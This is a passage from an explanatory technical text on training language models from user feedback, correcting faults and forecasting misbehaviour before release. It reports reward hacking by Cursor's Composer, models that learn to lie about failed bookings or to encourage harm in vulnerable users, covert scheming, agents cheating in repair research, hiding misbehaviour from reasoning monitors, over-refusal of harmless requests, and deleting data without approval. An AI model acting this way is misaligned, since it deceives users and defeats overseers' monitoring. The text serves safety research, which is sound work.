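Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that a frozen copy, made before this training began, gives to the same answer. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A larger β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63 with β at 0.1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so training can also reduce it by making both answers less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor.

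Alternatively, the developer can train a reward model on the pairs and use it to score answers that no user has seen.

A user who clicks a thumbs-down has usually seen only one answer, so most ratings don't compare two answers. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) therefore used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only a label of good or bad for each answer.

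Developers can also apply reinforcement learning to live use. They release a model, convert users' reactions into rewards, update the model and release it again.

### Cursor's training on accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains two of its models this way. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. The model handled over 400 million requests a day (Jain, 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*).

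Wrong suggestions distract programmers, so Cursor wanted the model to learn when to suggest nothing. In Jain's simplified example, the developers want a suggestion to appear only if it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. They set the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

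0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward will make no suggestion when p is lower. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's length.

To improve the model, the training program estimates the direction in which changing the weights would raise the average reward J:

∇J = average of [ ∇log π(a|s) × R(s, a) ]

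where s is the state of the code, a is what the model did and R is the reward. The average has to come from the current model's own actions, so after an update the old log no longer gives the right answer. Cursor therefore released each new version to users and collected fresh reactions, which took 1.5 to 2 hours per cycle.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Users benefited mainly from having fewer bad suggestions to dismiss.

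In March 2026, Cursor described the same approach for Composer, its coding agent, with a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that each version had to pass automated tests before release. In a comparison with live users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These are Cursor's own figures, given without a margin of error.

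Composer also learned two ways to hack its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a penalty. Cursor then counted those calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward again.

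Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because people with work to do will reject a bad answer. This is convincing for code that fails within the hour, but less so for a security flaw that nobody discovers for months, since the programmer will have accepted the code before then.

### Correcting for what the old model chose to say

Developers who can't release a new model every few hours have to train on logs from an older one. These logs record users' reactions only to the older model's responses. If the shop's agent never offered customers a replacement machine, its logs can't show how they would have reacted to that offer.

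If the old model gave the alternative answer at least sometimes, inverse propensity weighting can correct for how rarely it did. Suppose 1,000 users asked the same question:

| | Users who saw it | Users who liked it | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 900 | 540 | 60% |
| Answer B | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Total | 1,000 | 620 | 62% |

The raw average of 0.62 describes the old model, which chose A nine times out of ten. To estimate approval of a new model that would choose each answer half the time, the developer weights each reaction by how much more or less often the new model would give that answer:

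estimate = (1/n) Σ [ π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ|xᵢ) ] × rᵢ

For user i, xᵢ is the question and aᵢ the answer. The reaction rᵢ is 1 if the user liked the answer and 0 otherwise. π is the new model and π₀ is now the old model that produced the log. Reactions to A get a weight of 0.5 / 0.9, or 0.556, and reactions to B get 0.5 / 0.1, or 5. The estimate is

(540 × 0.556 + 80 × 5) / 1,000 = (300 + 400) / 1,000 = 0.70

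The calculation assumes that chance decided which users saw B. If the old model gave B mainly to people with easy questions, their 80% approval may partly reflect how easy the questions were. The developer then needs the old model's probabilities for each kind of question, so the harness should log them when the model responds.

Missing ratings can also distort the result. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) adjusts for this by estimating how likely each user was to leave a rating and giving more weight to ratings from users who seldom do. It also divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. In the example, the weights add up to 1,000, so the result is still 0.70.

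### When the weights become too unstable

Suppose the old model had shown B to only 10 of the 1,000 users. Each of their reactions would have a weight of 50, and if one of them changed her mind, the estimate would move by 0.05. A common check is the effective sample size:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is the weight of reaction i. It is 360 when 100 users saw B, which means that the 1,000 weighted reactions are worth about as much as 360 ordinary ones. When only 10 users saw B, it is 40. The margin of error then grows from roughly 5 percentage points either way to 14. No single cut-off suits every purpose, but a developer who needs to detect a difference of five points should not use the second estimate. If nobody saw B, no weighting can recover the answer. Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, state the condition formally: the old system must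 have had some chance of making every choice the new one might make.

Long answers usually make the weights unusable. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences multiply. If the new model makes each token of a 200-token answer 5% more likely than the old one did, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If each token is 5% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) shows in a simulation that most weights for long answers come out close to zero and the correction does almost nothing. Companies that rent a model also often can't get these probabilities. Weighting therefore works better for choosing among a few options, such as which of five standard instructions to give the model, than for free text.

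Both groups of researchers get round this by treating similar texts as related. Kiyohara and colleagues pool reactions to sentences with similar content, and report a fivefold gain in performance in a test on personalised film descriptions. Xiang and colleagues have a language model grade the new model's answers, then correct the average using old answers that people had labelled:

estimate = average grade of the new answers + weighted average of (human label − grade) on the old answers

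Old answers count for more if they are closer in meaning to the new ones. If the grader gives the new answers an average of 0.80 but scored similar old ones 0.10 too high, the estimate is 0.70. The estimate depends on how the program measures similarity, and the program may treat "I've refunded $480" and "I've refunded $48" as almost the same answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even with a perfect correction, a developer would learn only how much users will like the new model. Users in a trial liked the GPT-4o update, but it was overly flattering, validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

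OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published three days later, says that the GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that together these weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, but it reports no experiment in which it removed one change at a time.

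Before release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and several were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI also tried the model with a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. Ratings were also part of the new training reward, so the trial was prone to miss the same faults as the training. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

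OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

In the first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, change its training methods and system prompts, and let more users test models before release. In the second, it promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release, even when the trial results look good and the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also planned an optional early trial and promised to announce even subtle updates.

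### When a model learns whom to please

OpenAI noticed the problem within days because so many people received the flattery. Williams and colleagues showed that training on feedback can also produce harmful behaviour that most users never see. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model's ticket-booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave better ratings when it encouraged them.

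The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart using background notes, which implied that the 2% were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result held when the notes distinguished the groups in other ways.

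A reviewer who read 75 of these conversations at random would have a 22% chance of seeing none of the vulnerable users. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either, since the model scored no worse on them than the original. Adding safety examples improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Having a second model remove harmful conversations before training often worked better, but in the booking setting it led the model to talk users out of booking instead of lying to them, which would be harder to detect.

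When the researchers had a trained model reason before answering, in its reasoning traces it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Someone who relied on those traces would think the model meant to help.

These users were language models, and the researchers had designed some of them to reward bad advice. The experiments show that a very small group of such users can be enough to teach a model to give bad advice, but they can't show how many real people would reward it.

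### Deciding which reactions to trust

Later studies have looked for ways to keep misleading reactions out of training. Liu and colleagues examined real chat logs and tested whether a model learns more from the content of a user's feedback, such as a request for clarification, than from whether the feedback is positive or negative. Using the content helped on short questions written by researchers, but not on longer and more complex ones.

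In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied small models that trained every night on their own successful attempts from that day. The tasks came from a simulated online shop, and the experiments varied how success was judged. When it was judged by the true outcome, the average score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its score rose to 55 and then fell to 27 by the end of the second week.

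Kongsilp also tried using a separate model, which stayed fixed during training, to interpret users' reactions. One version counted politeness as approval. In a typical case, a shopper asked for loafers, the agent bought nothing, and the shopper thanked it for trying. Three of five runs collapsed after the agent trained on one to three such cases on the first night.

The next version of the judge first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and ignored it if it wasn't. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and abandoned attempts as successes, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. Four of five runs then stayed close to the best possible result for two weeks. By day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, although few of the attempts they had learned from were failures. Kongsilp doesn't know why. The strict judge accepted only about two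 attempts a day, but runs with even fewer had kept their gains for two weeks in an earlier experiment.

Reading reactions correctly wasn't enough to identify successful attempts when users couldn't see the result. In a customer service test, the simulated customers saw the conversation but not the company's database, and often thanked the agent sincerely after it had failed. Of the attempts the judge accepted, 80% were failures. After training on the accepted attempts, the larger of the two models completed 4% of its test tasks, down from 23%. Its score also fell, to 13%, when it trained only on true successes, so the failures may not account for the whole decline.

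Kongsilp recommends learning from a user's verdict only if she could check the result, ignoring unclear reactions, and including outcomes that someone has verified. Kongsilp used only small models and simulated users, but the advice is sensible for larger systems too. Later actions such as returns and cancellations may also reveal failures that a polite user didn't mention. The coffee machine customer could see that $480 had arrived, but not that the September policy allowed her only $48. Before using her thumbs-up in training, the provider would need the shop to check the payment against that policy.

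## Training against faults that reviewers found

Once someone has checked the $480 refund against the September policy and confirmed the fault, the shop and its provider can choose how to repair it. The options range from changing that one shop's agent to changing what every later model learns. A wider repair needs more evidence from the review, takes longer to undo and can damage more behaviour that was fine.

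### Repairs in order of reach

The shop can change the prompt or a tool. It could delete the March file, tell the agent to check the date of any policy, or have the payment system block large refunds for scratches. Reviewers have to show that the change stops the error in a replay and does no harm in some ordinary cases. The repair takes effect the same day, and the shop can reverse it as quickly. But the model itself doesn't change, so it may follow the next outdated file. The agent may also apply the new instruction too broadly, for example by rejecting valid policies that have no date.

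If training taught the model to ignore dates, the provider can fix the task that rewarded this. For example, if a grader gave full marks whenever a simulated customer was happy, the provider could make it compare the refund with the current policy instead. The review has to use the training logs to identify which tasks rewarded the fault, as OpenAI's review did after July 2026. The fault may return in a new form, as it did when Cursor's Composer stopped making invalid tool calls and began asking needless questions.

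A new task can also teach a model to refuse too much. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust* describes IH-Challenge, a set of tasks that trains models to give priority to system instructions, then the developer's, then the user's, and last to text from tools. Models trained on conflicts between these sources tend to learn the shortcut of rejecting harmless requests to be safe. OpenAI therefore designed simple tasks that a short program can score and that offer no easy shortcut.

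Fine-tuning on corrected transcripts means training the model further on examples of what it should have done. The review has to supply the transcript, the step where the agent went wrong and the right action at that step. The provider can train on the corrected version alone or use both versions as a preference pair. The main danger is that the model learns only the specific case. If every correction ends in a 10% refund, the model may learn to pay 10% whatever the policy says. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a game. Because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. To avoid this, the provider would vary the dates, percentages and products, and include some customers to whom the March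 policy still applies because they bought their machines in August.

The provider could instead add a penalty through a reward model, in this case a grader trained on reviewers' labels, so that during reinforcement learning

reward = task score − λ × p

where p is the grader's estimate of the probability that the fault occurred and λ sets the size of the penalty. This extends the repair to situations that no reviewer has corrected. The review has to supply many labelled transcripts, including harmless ones that resemble the fault, and the grader's error rates. Suppose a correct refund earns 1 point and λ is 2. If the grader wrongly gives some correct refunds a p of 0.6, each loses 1.2 points, and the model learns to avoid making them. If the grader overlooks some wrong refunds, the model goes on earning points for those.

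The broadest fix is to filter the training data so that the model never learns from examples of the fault. Reviewers have to supply a reliable filter and evidence that the examples cause the behaviour, and that evidence is hard to get without retraining. The fix takes effect only with the next training run. A crude filter may also remove examples the model needs. If it drops every conversation that mentions an expired policy, for instance, the model can't learn from those conversations how to recognise one.

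Companies often use several repairs together. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff trying out a long-running model saw failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more control. It then restored limited access. Making all these changes at once is sensible for preventing harm, but it makes it hard to tell which repair worked.

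### Before-and-after rates

In 2025, OpenAI trained its models o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about written rules against scheming before acting. Across a range of tests, the rate of covert actions, such as hiding information from the user, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained. OpenAI also warns that the models may have become better at recognising tests. For this to explain the whole drop in o3's rate, o3 would have had to recognise about 97% of the tests it would otherwise have failed. That is a very high rate, but the figures alone can't rule it out.

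OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a larger drop, in attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning to train another model on it. Automated attackers succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. The evaluation was adaptive, so it is less likely that the newer model had only learned to resist a fixed list of attacks. However, OpenAI combines training with classifiers and restrictions on how customers can use the model, so the figures don't show how much the training contributed.

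An improvement in one version may not last into the next. GPT-6 Astra broke restrictions less often than its predecessor, but GPT-6.1 Astra got worse again. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the newer model was less honest about what it had done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI cancelled the release and hoped to train the same base model further.

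### Automated repair research

Finding a repair usually means trying many methods and checking each for side effects. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do this for ten faults, including deception, sycophancy, privacy violations and reward hacking. For each fault, they chose a small model of roughly 2 to 7 billion weights that showed it. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any score. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single processor. The agents were not allowed to train on test data or on answers from a stronger model, and a monitor read their code to enforce this.

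Each fault had three to five benchmarks. The researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had covered:

share of gap closed = (score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improved from 0.60 to 0.90 would have closed 75% of the gap. The researchers combined the shares of the gap closed on the n benchmarks using the geometric mean, which is the nth root of their product. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 60%, but the geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore couldn't get a good score by repairing only what one benchmark measured. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

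Anthropic, where part of the team worked, reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also improved on the original model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also nearly always improved results in Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But when agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

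For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods. Chen and colleagues implemented the resulting 30 ideas, which covered seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans closed 20%, but the 20% is the average of six people's proposals. The agents' best method did only "20% better" than the best human proposal.

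Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted one idea each time and could not revise it after seeing a result. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a standard error of three points, the highest score would on average be about eight points too high. Researchers at leading AI companies might also have had more time, resources and incentive to develop stronger ideas. Chen and colleagues think the result supports dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks and refining the methods that agents find.

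A monitor read all 1,601 of the agents' attempts, including the reasoning traces, and confirmed cheating in 39. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Others imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result. The monitor was also Opus 4.8. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating because the model still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, though later models may not do so.

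In another test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, worked to repair an early version of Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best used only about 2,400 examples. The repaired model scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Petri was a weaker test here because Sonnet 5 had been choosing the training data to raise that score. The researchers did not check whether any of the repairs would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

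In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had already reported an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training). Both projects chose faults that researchers could already measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about research tasks where no such measure exists and people struggle to judge the work. Automated research could then contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, and leave a company wrongly confident that its next model is safe.

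A fault that a reviewer has just found in the logs usually has no benchmark, so an automated researcher has nothing to optimise. Someone first has to turn a few transcripts into a test that provokes the fault reliably without looking like a test. Chen and colleagues suggest automating this step too, but have not yet done so.

### Why a signal weakens once a model trains on it

Suppose the shop's provider wants to stop its model from claiming refunds it never made. Some of the false claims are obvious ("I've refunded you"), while others are subtle ("your refund is on its way"). The provider has a detector that catches 95% of the obvious claims and 20% of the subtle ones, and never raises a false alarm. It adds a penalty for every transcript the detector flags. With invented figures, the result might be:

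| Share of transcripts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious false claim | 8% | 0.2% |
| Subtle false claim | 2% | 5% |
| Any false claim | 10% | 5.2% |
| Flagged by the detector | 8% | 1.2% |

The share of flagged transcripts has fallen by 85%, but the share with false claims by only about half. The detector caught 80% of false claims before training and now catches 23%. If the provider corrected the new flag rate using the old sensitivity of 80%, it would estimate that 1.5% of transcripts contain a false claim, when the true figure is 5.2%.

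Training can have this effect without any intent on the model's part. It made the penalised wording rarer but did not discourage wording that the detector missed. The penalty may still be worthwhile, since it halved the number of false claims. But the provider can no longer use the detector to measure how well the repair worked, and reviewers who search later logs with it will miss most of the remaining false claims.

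The same conflict affects reasoning traces, which are often the best evidence of what a model was trying to do. Baker and others found in 2025 that penalising a model for reasoning that a monitor flags can remove any mention of the misbehaviour from the traces without stopping it. The traces would then no longer help reviewers notice the misbehaviour.

### Hiding reasoning traces from graders

To avoid this, developers can show the traces to monitors but not to the graders that set the reward. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under these guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning and should instead penalise attempts to exploit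 the test environment. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases.

Keeping reasoning traces hidden from graders has proved difficult. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward function while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and it went unnoticed for a long time. A separate, smaller error had already exposed some of Opus 4.6's traces.

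OpenAI made a similar mistake in training some of its recent models. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research mostly agreed with the company's analysis, which gave evidence that the mistake had not made the models harder to monitor. A limited amount of accidental grading of a model's chain of thought may therefore do little damage, but the analysis doesn't show that deliberately penalising bad thoughts would be safe.

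Hiding the traces also doesn't guarantee they will stay informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can make models better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Some design changes also let models do more without writing anything down. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

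Banning all training that shapes reasoning would rule out some useful repairs. OpenAI's training against scheming taught o3 to reason about a set of rules, and the company says that its results depend on being able to read and trust that reasoning. Chen and colleagues suggest training automated researchers on tests of monitorability, so that their reasoning reveals more of what they are doing. This would reward models for disclosing their thoughts, unlike a penalty for suspicious thoughts, which rewards leaving them out. However, a model could still learn to write whatever reasoning scores well. The case for an exception to a ban is strongest when the amount of training is small, the developer records which traces it used, and evidence other than the traces can show whether behaviour improved.

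Developers can also use traces to find faults without grading the traces themselves. If a reviewer sees in a trace that an agent is exploiting a broken grader, developers can fix the grader and still base the reward only on the agent's actions. But if they keep adjusting the training until no trace looks suspicious, they still put some indirect pressure on the traces.

### Held-out detectors

The provider can check whether training fixed the fault by using a detector that was not involved in the training. Suppose it had held back a second detector, which compares the agent's claims with the shop's payment records and catches 70% of false claims, whether obvious or subtle. This detector would flag 7% of transcripts before training and 3.6% afterwards. The provider would see that false claims had fallen by about half, and that the 85% drop on the first detector overstated the improvement.

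A held-out detector is most useful if it relies on different information from the detector used in training. Two language models that read the same conversation with the same instructions will probably miss many of the same cases, so training against one would also weaken the other. Payment records are a better check because rewording a claim does not change them. The provider would still have to remeasure the detector's sensitivity on a fresh sample after training.

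Developers can make a held-out detector less reliable by using it to choose between versions of a model, even if they never train on it. If a provider trains 20 versions and releases the one with the fewest flags, it will favour versions whose faults the detector misses. To address this, Chen and colleagues used their unseen benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then tested the chosen ones on Petri, which they had not used to make the choice.

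A repair can improve a model's behaviour while making its reasoning trace less informative, so the trace needs a separate check. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment. A developer who measures it only at the end may find that it has fallen but be unable to tell which repair caused the drop.

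## Replaying past conversations on a new model before release

Suppose the provider has trained its model to check a policy's date before it pays a refund. Tests built from difficult cases may show that the fix works, but not how often the new model will make mistakes in ordinary use. To estimate that, the provider can take logged conversations, remove the old model's replies, have the new model answer the same customers, and count the mistakes.

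OpenAI uses this method under the name Deployment Simulation. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described it in five steps:

1. A program picks user messages at random from recent, de-identified conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to that message (the prefix) and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
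3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. A language model with fixed instructions grades every reply for each tracked fault. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader counts the faults in real conversations with the new model.

If the grader flags 20 of 100,000 simulated replies for a fault, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. The grader makes mistakes, so both the forecast and the later count measure how often replies are flagged, which may differ from how often the fault occurs. This kind of replay needs only one new reply per conversation, unlike a replay that looks for the cause of one failure, because the result is a total across all the conversations.

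### How close the forecasts came

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, involving the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business customers and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 faults, from hateful content to false claims about using a tool.

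They measured error as a factor. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5. That was the median error across the predictions, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Some errors were far larger, as these figures for GPT-5.4 show:

| Fault (per 100,000 replies) | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
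|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would roughly triple. It predicted that the rates of the last two faults would fall, but they rose. Its forecast was too low by a factor of 21 for calculator hacking, in which the model uses the web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search.

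The simplest baseline is to assume that the new model will behave like the last one. Deployment Simulation came closer than this baseline for 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was slightly worse. The other baseline used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", conversations that had made earlier models misbehave, and converted the results into estimated rates. Deployment Simulation came closer for six of the nine faults that both methods covered.

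Williams and colleagues put more weight on faults whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation beat the no-change assumption in 8 of these 11 cases and in 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most to a developer, but nobody knows before release which rates will change, and selecting them afterwards puts a baseline that predicts no change at a disadvantage.

The 92% success rate in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reflects the same selection. It measures how often simulation correctly predicted whether a fault would become more or less common, and comes from 12 correct predictions out of 13, all for large changes in disallowed content. Predictions based on challenging prompts were right in seven of those 13 cases. Over all 27 comparisons, including small changes, simulation-based predictions were right 20 times and those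 based on challenging prompts 16 times.

The researchers registered their GPT-5.4 predictions before looking at the outcomes, so that they couldn't fit the forecasts to the results. They registered a first set on 6 March, then improved the simulation and registered a second on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team inspected the outcomes. The model had already been released by then, so only the March set could have informed the decision to release it, and that set was not significantly better than either baseline. The April set at first clearly beat the baseline of challenging prompts, but the researchers then found an error that had weakened that baseline. Because they corrected it after seeing the outcomes, they don't treat the remaining advantage as confirmatory.

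Deployment Simulation did better at discovering calculator hacking than at predicting its rate. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit found it when the researchers later simulated that model's release. They know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT conversations from the period. Finding one fairly common fault in hindsight is limited evidence that the audit would find the next one.

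Replayed conversations also give a model few signs that it is being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% for traditional tests. A model that behaves well in a replay is therefore less likely to be doing so only because it recognises a test, which was a worry about OpenAI's results from training against scheming.

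### Why very rare faults escape

Suppose a fault occurs once in 200,000 messages, and the developer simulates 200,000 replies. The chance that none of them contains the fault is

(1 − 1/200,000)²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So the sample misses the fault about 37% of the time, even with a perfect grader. For a 95% chance of seeing it, the developer would need about 600,000 replies. Finding a single case would still leave the rate uncertain, since one case in 200,000 replies is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 8 million to one in 36,000. OpenAI gives one in 200,000 as the lowest rate its experiments could measure. At that rate, a service that answers 100 million messages a day would produce the fault 500 times a day.

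An unknown fault must occur more often than a known one to be detected. The GPT-5.4 audit covered about 700,000 real conversations and found no new type of misalignment. From this, Williams and colleagues rule out any new type that occurs more than about once in 35,000 replies, assuming that there are at most ten new types and that the audit catches every type that appears at least ten times in the sample.

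Other methods focus on rare failures. A jailbreak that fails thousands of times in testing might still succeed once in a million tries. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* describes a way to estimate how likely various prompts are to produce a harmful response, and to extrapolate from the few failures seen before release to the much larger number of attempts afterwards.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling. They take answers from a source where harmful ones are more common and apply the same kind of weighting that developers use on old logs. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri get such answers by blending a small model with a version of it that has had less safety training.

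These two sampling methods estimate how a model will respond to given prompts. A developer still needs logs, or some other source, to know how often users will send those prompts. Williams and colleagues suggest combining the two by oversampling the riskier conversations and correcting for this in the total, but they haven't yet tried it.

### Simulating the results of tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder because its next step depends on what its tools return. Letting an untested model use the real tools could cause the harm the test was meant to predict, and logged results can't be reused once the model makes a different request.

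OpenAI therefore has another language model write the tool results. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 runs of its coding agent by OpenAI employees, and gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the original run, so that the same request gets the same result, including temporary failures;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which the simulator can execute commands;
- a database of past requests and results from other runs;
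- access to network services that lets it read but not change anything.

To measure realism, they showed a GPT-5.4 judge a real and a simulated ending of the same run and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without this help and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is close to chance. The simulator was also GPT-5.4, so a different judge might have told the endings apart more often. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, where GPT-5.6 Sol was both the agent and the judge, simulated runs passed as real 42% of the time.

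A simulated search result can be realistic and still be wrong. Suppose the old refund agent searched for "damaged machine" and found the March policy, while the new one searches for "current refund policy". The simulator has to predict which policy the new search would return. Either would look convincing to a judge, but one leads to a refund of $48 and the other probably to $480. With a copy of the shop's document store from that day, the simulator could run the search instead of predicting its result.

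The GPT-5.6 system card gives some evidence that forecasts for agents can be accurate. In simulated coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that users would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI then found increases of similar size when it monitored its own staff's use of the model. However, some of the simulation's prefixes came from staff already working with a near-final version of the model, so this was an easier test than forecasting from the old model's logs alone.

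### When users and their requests change

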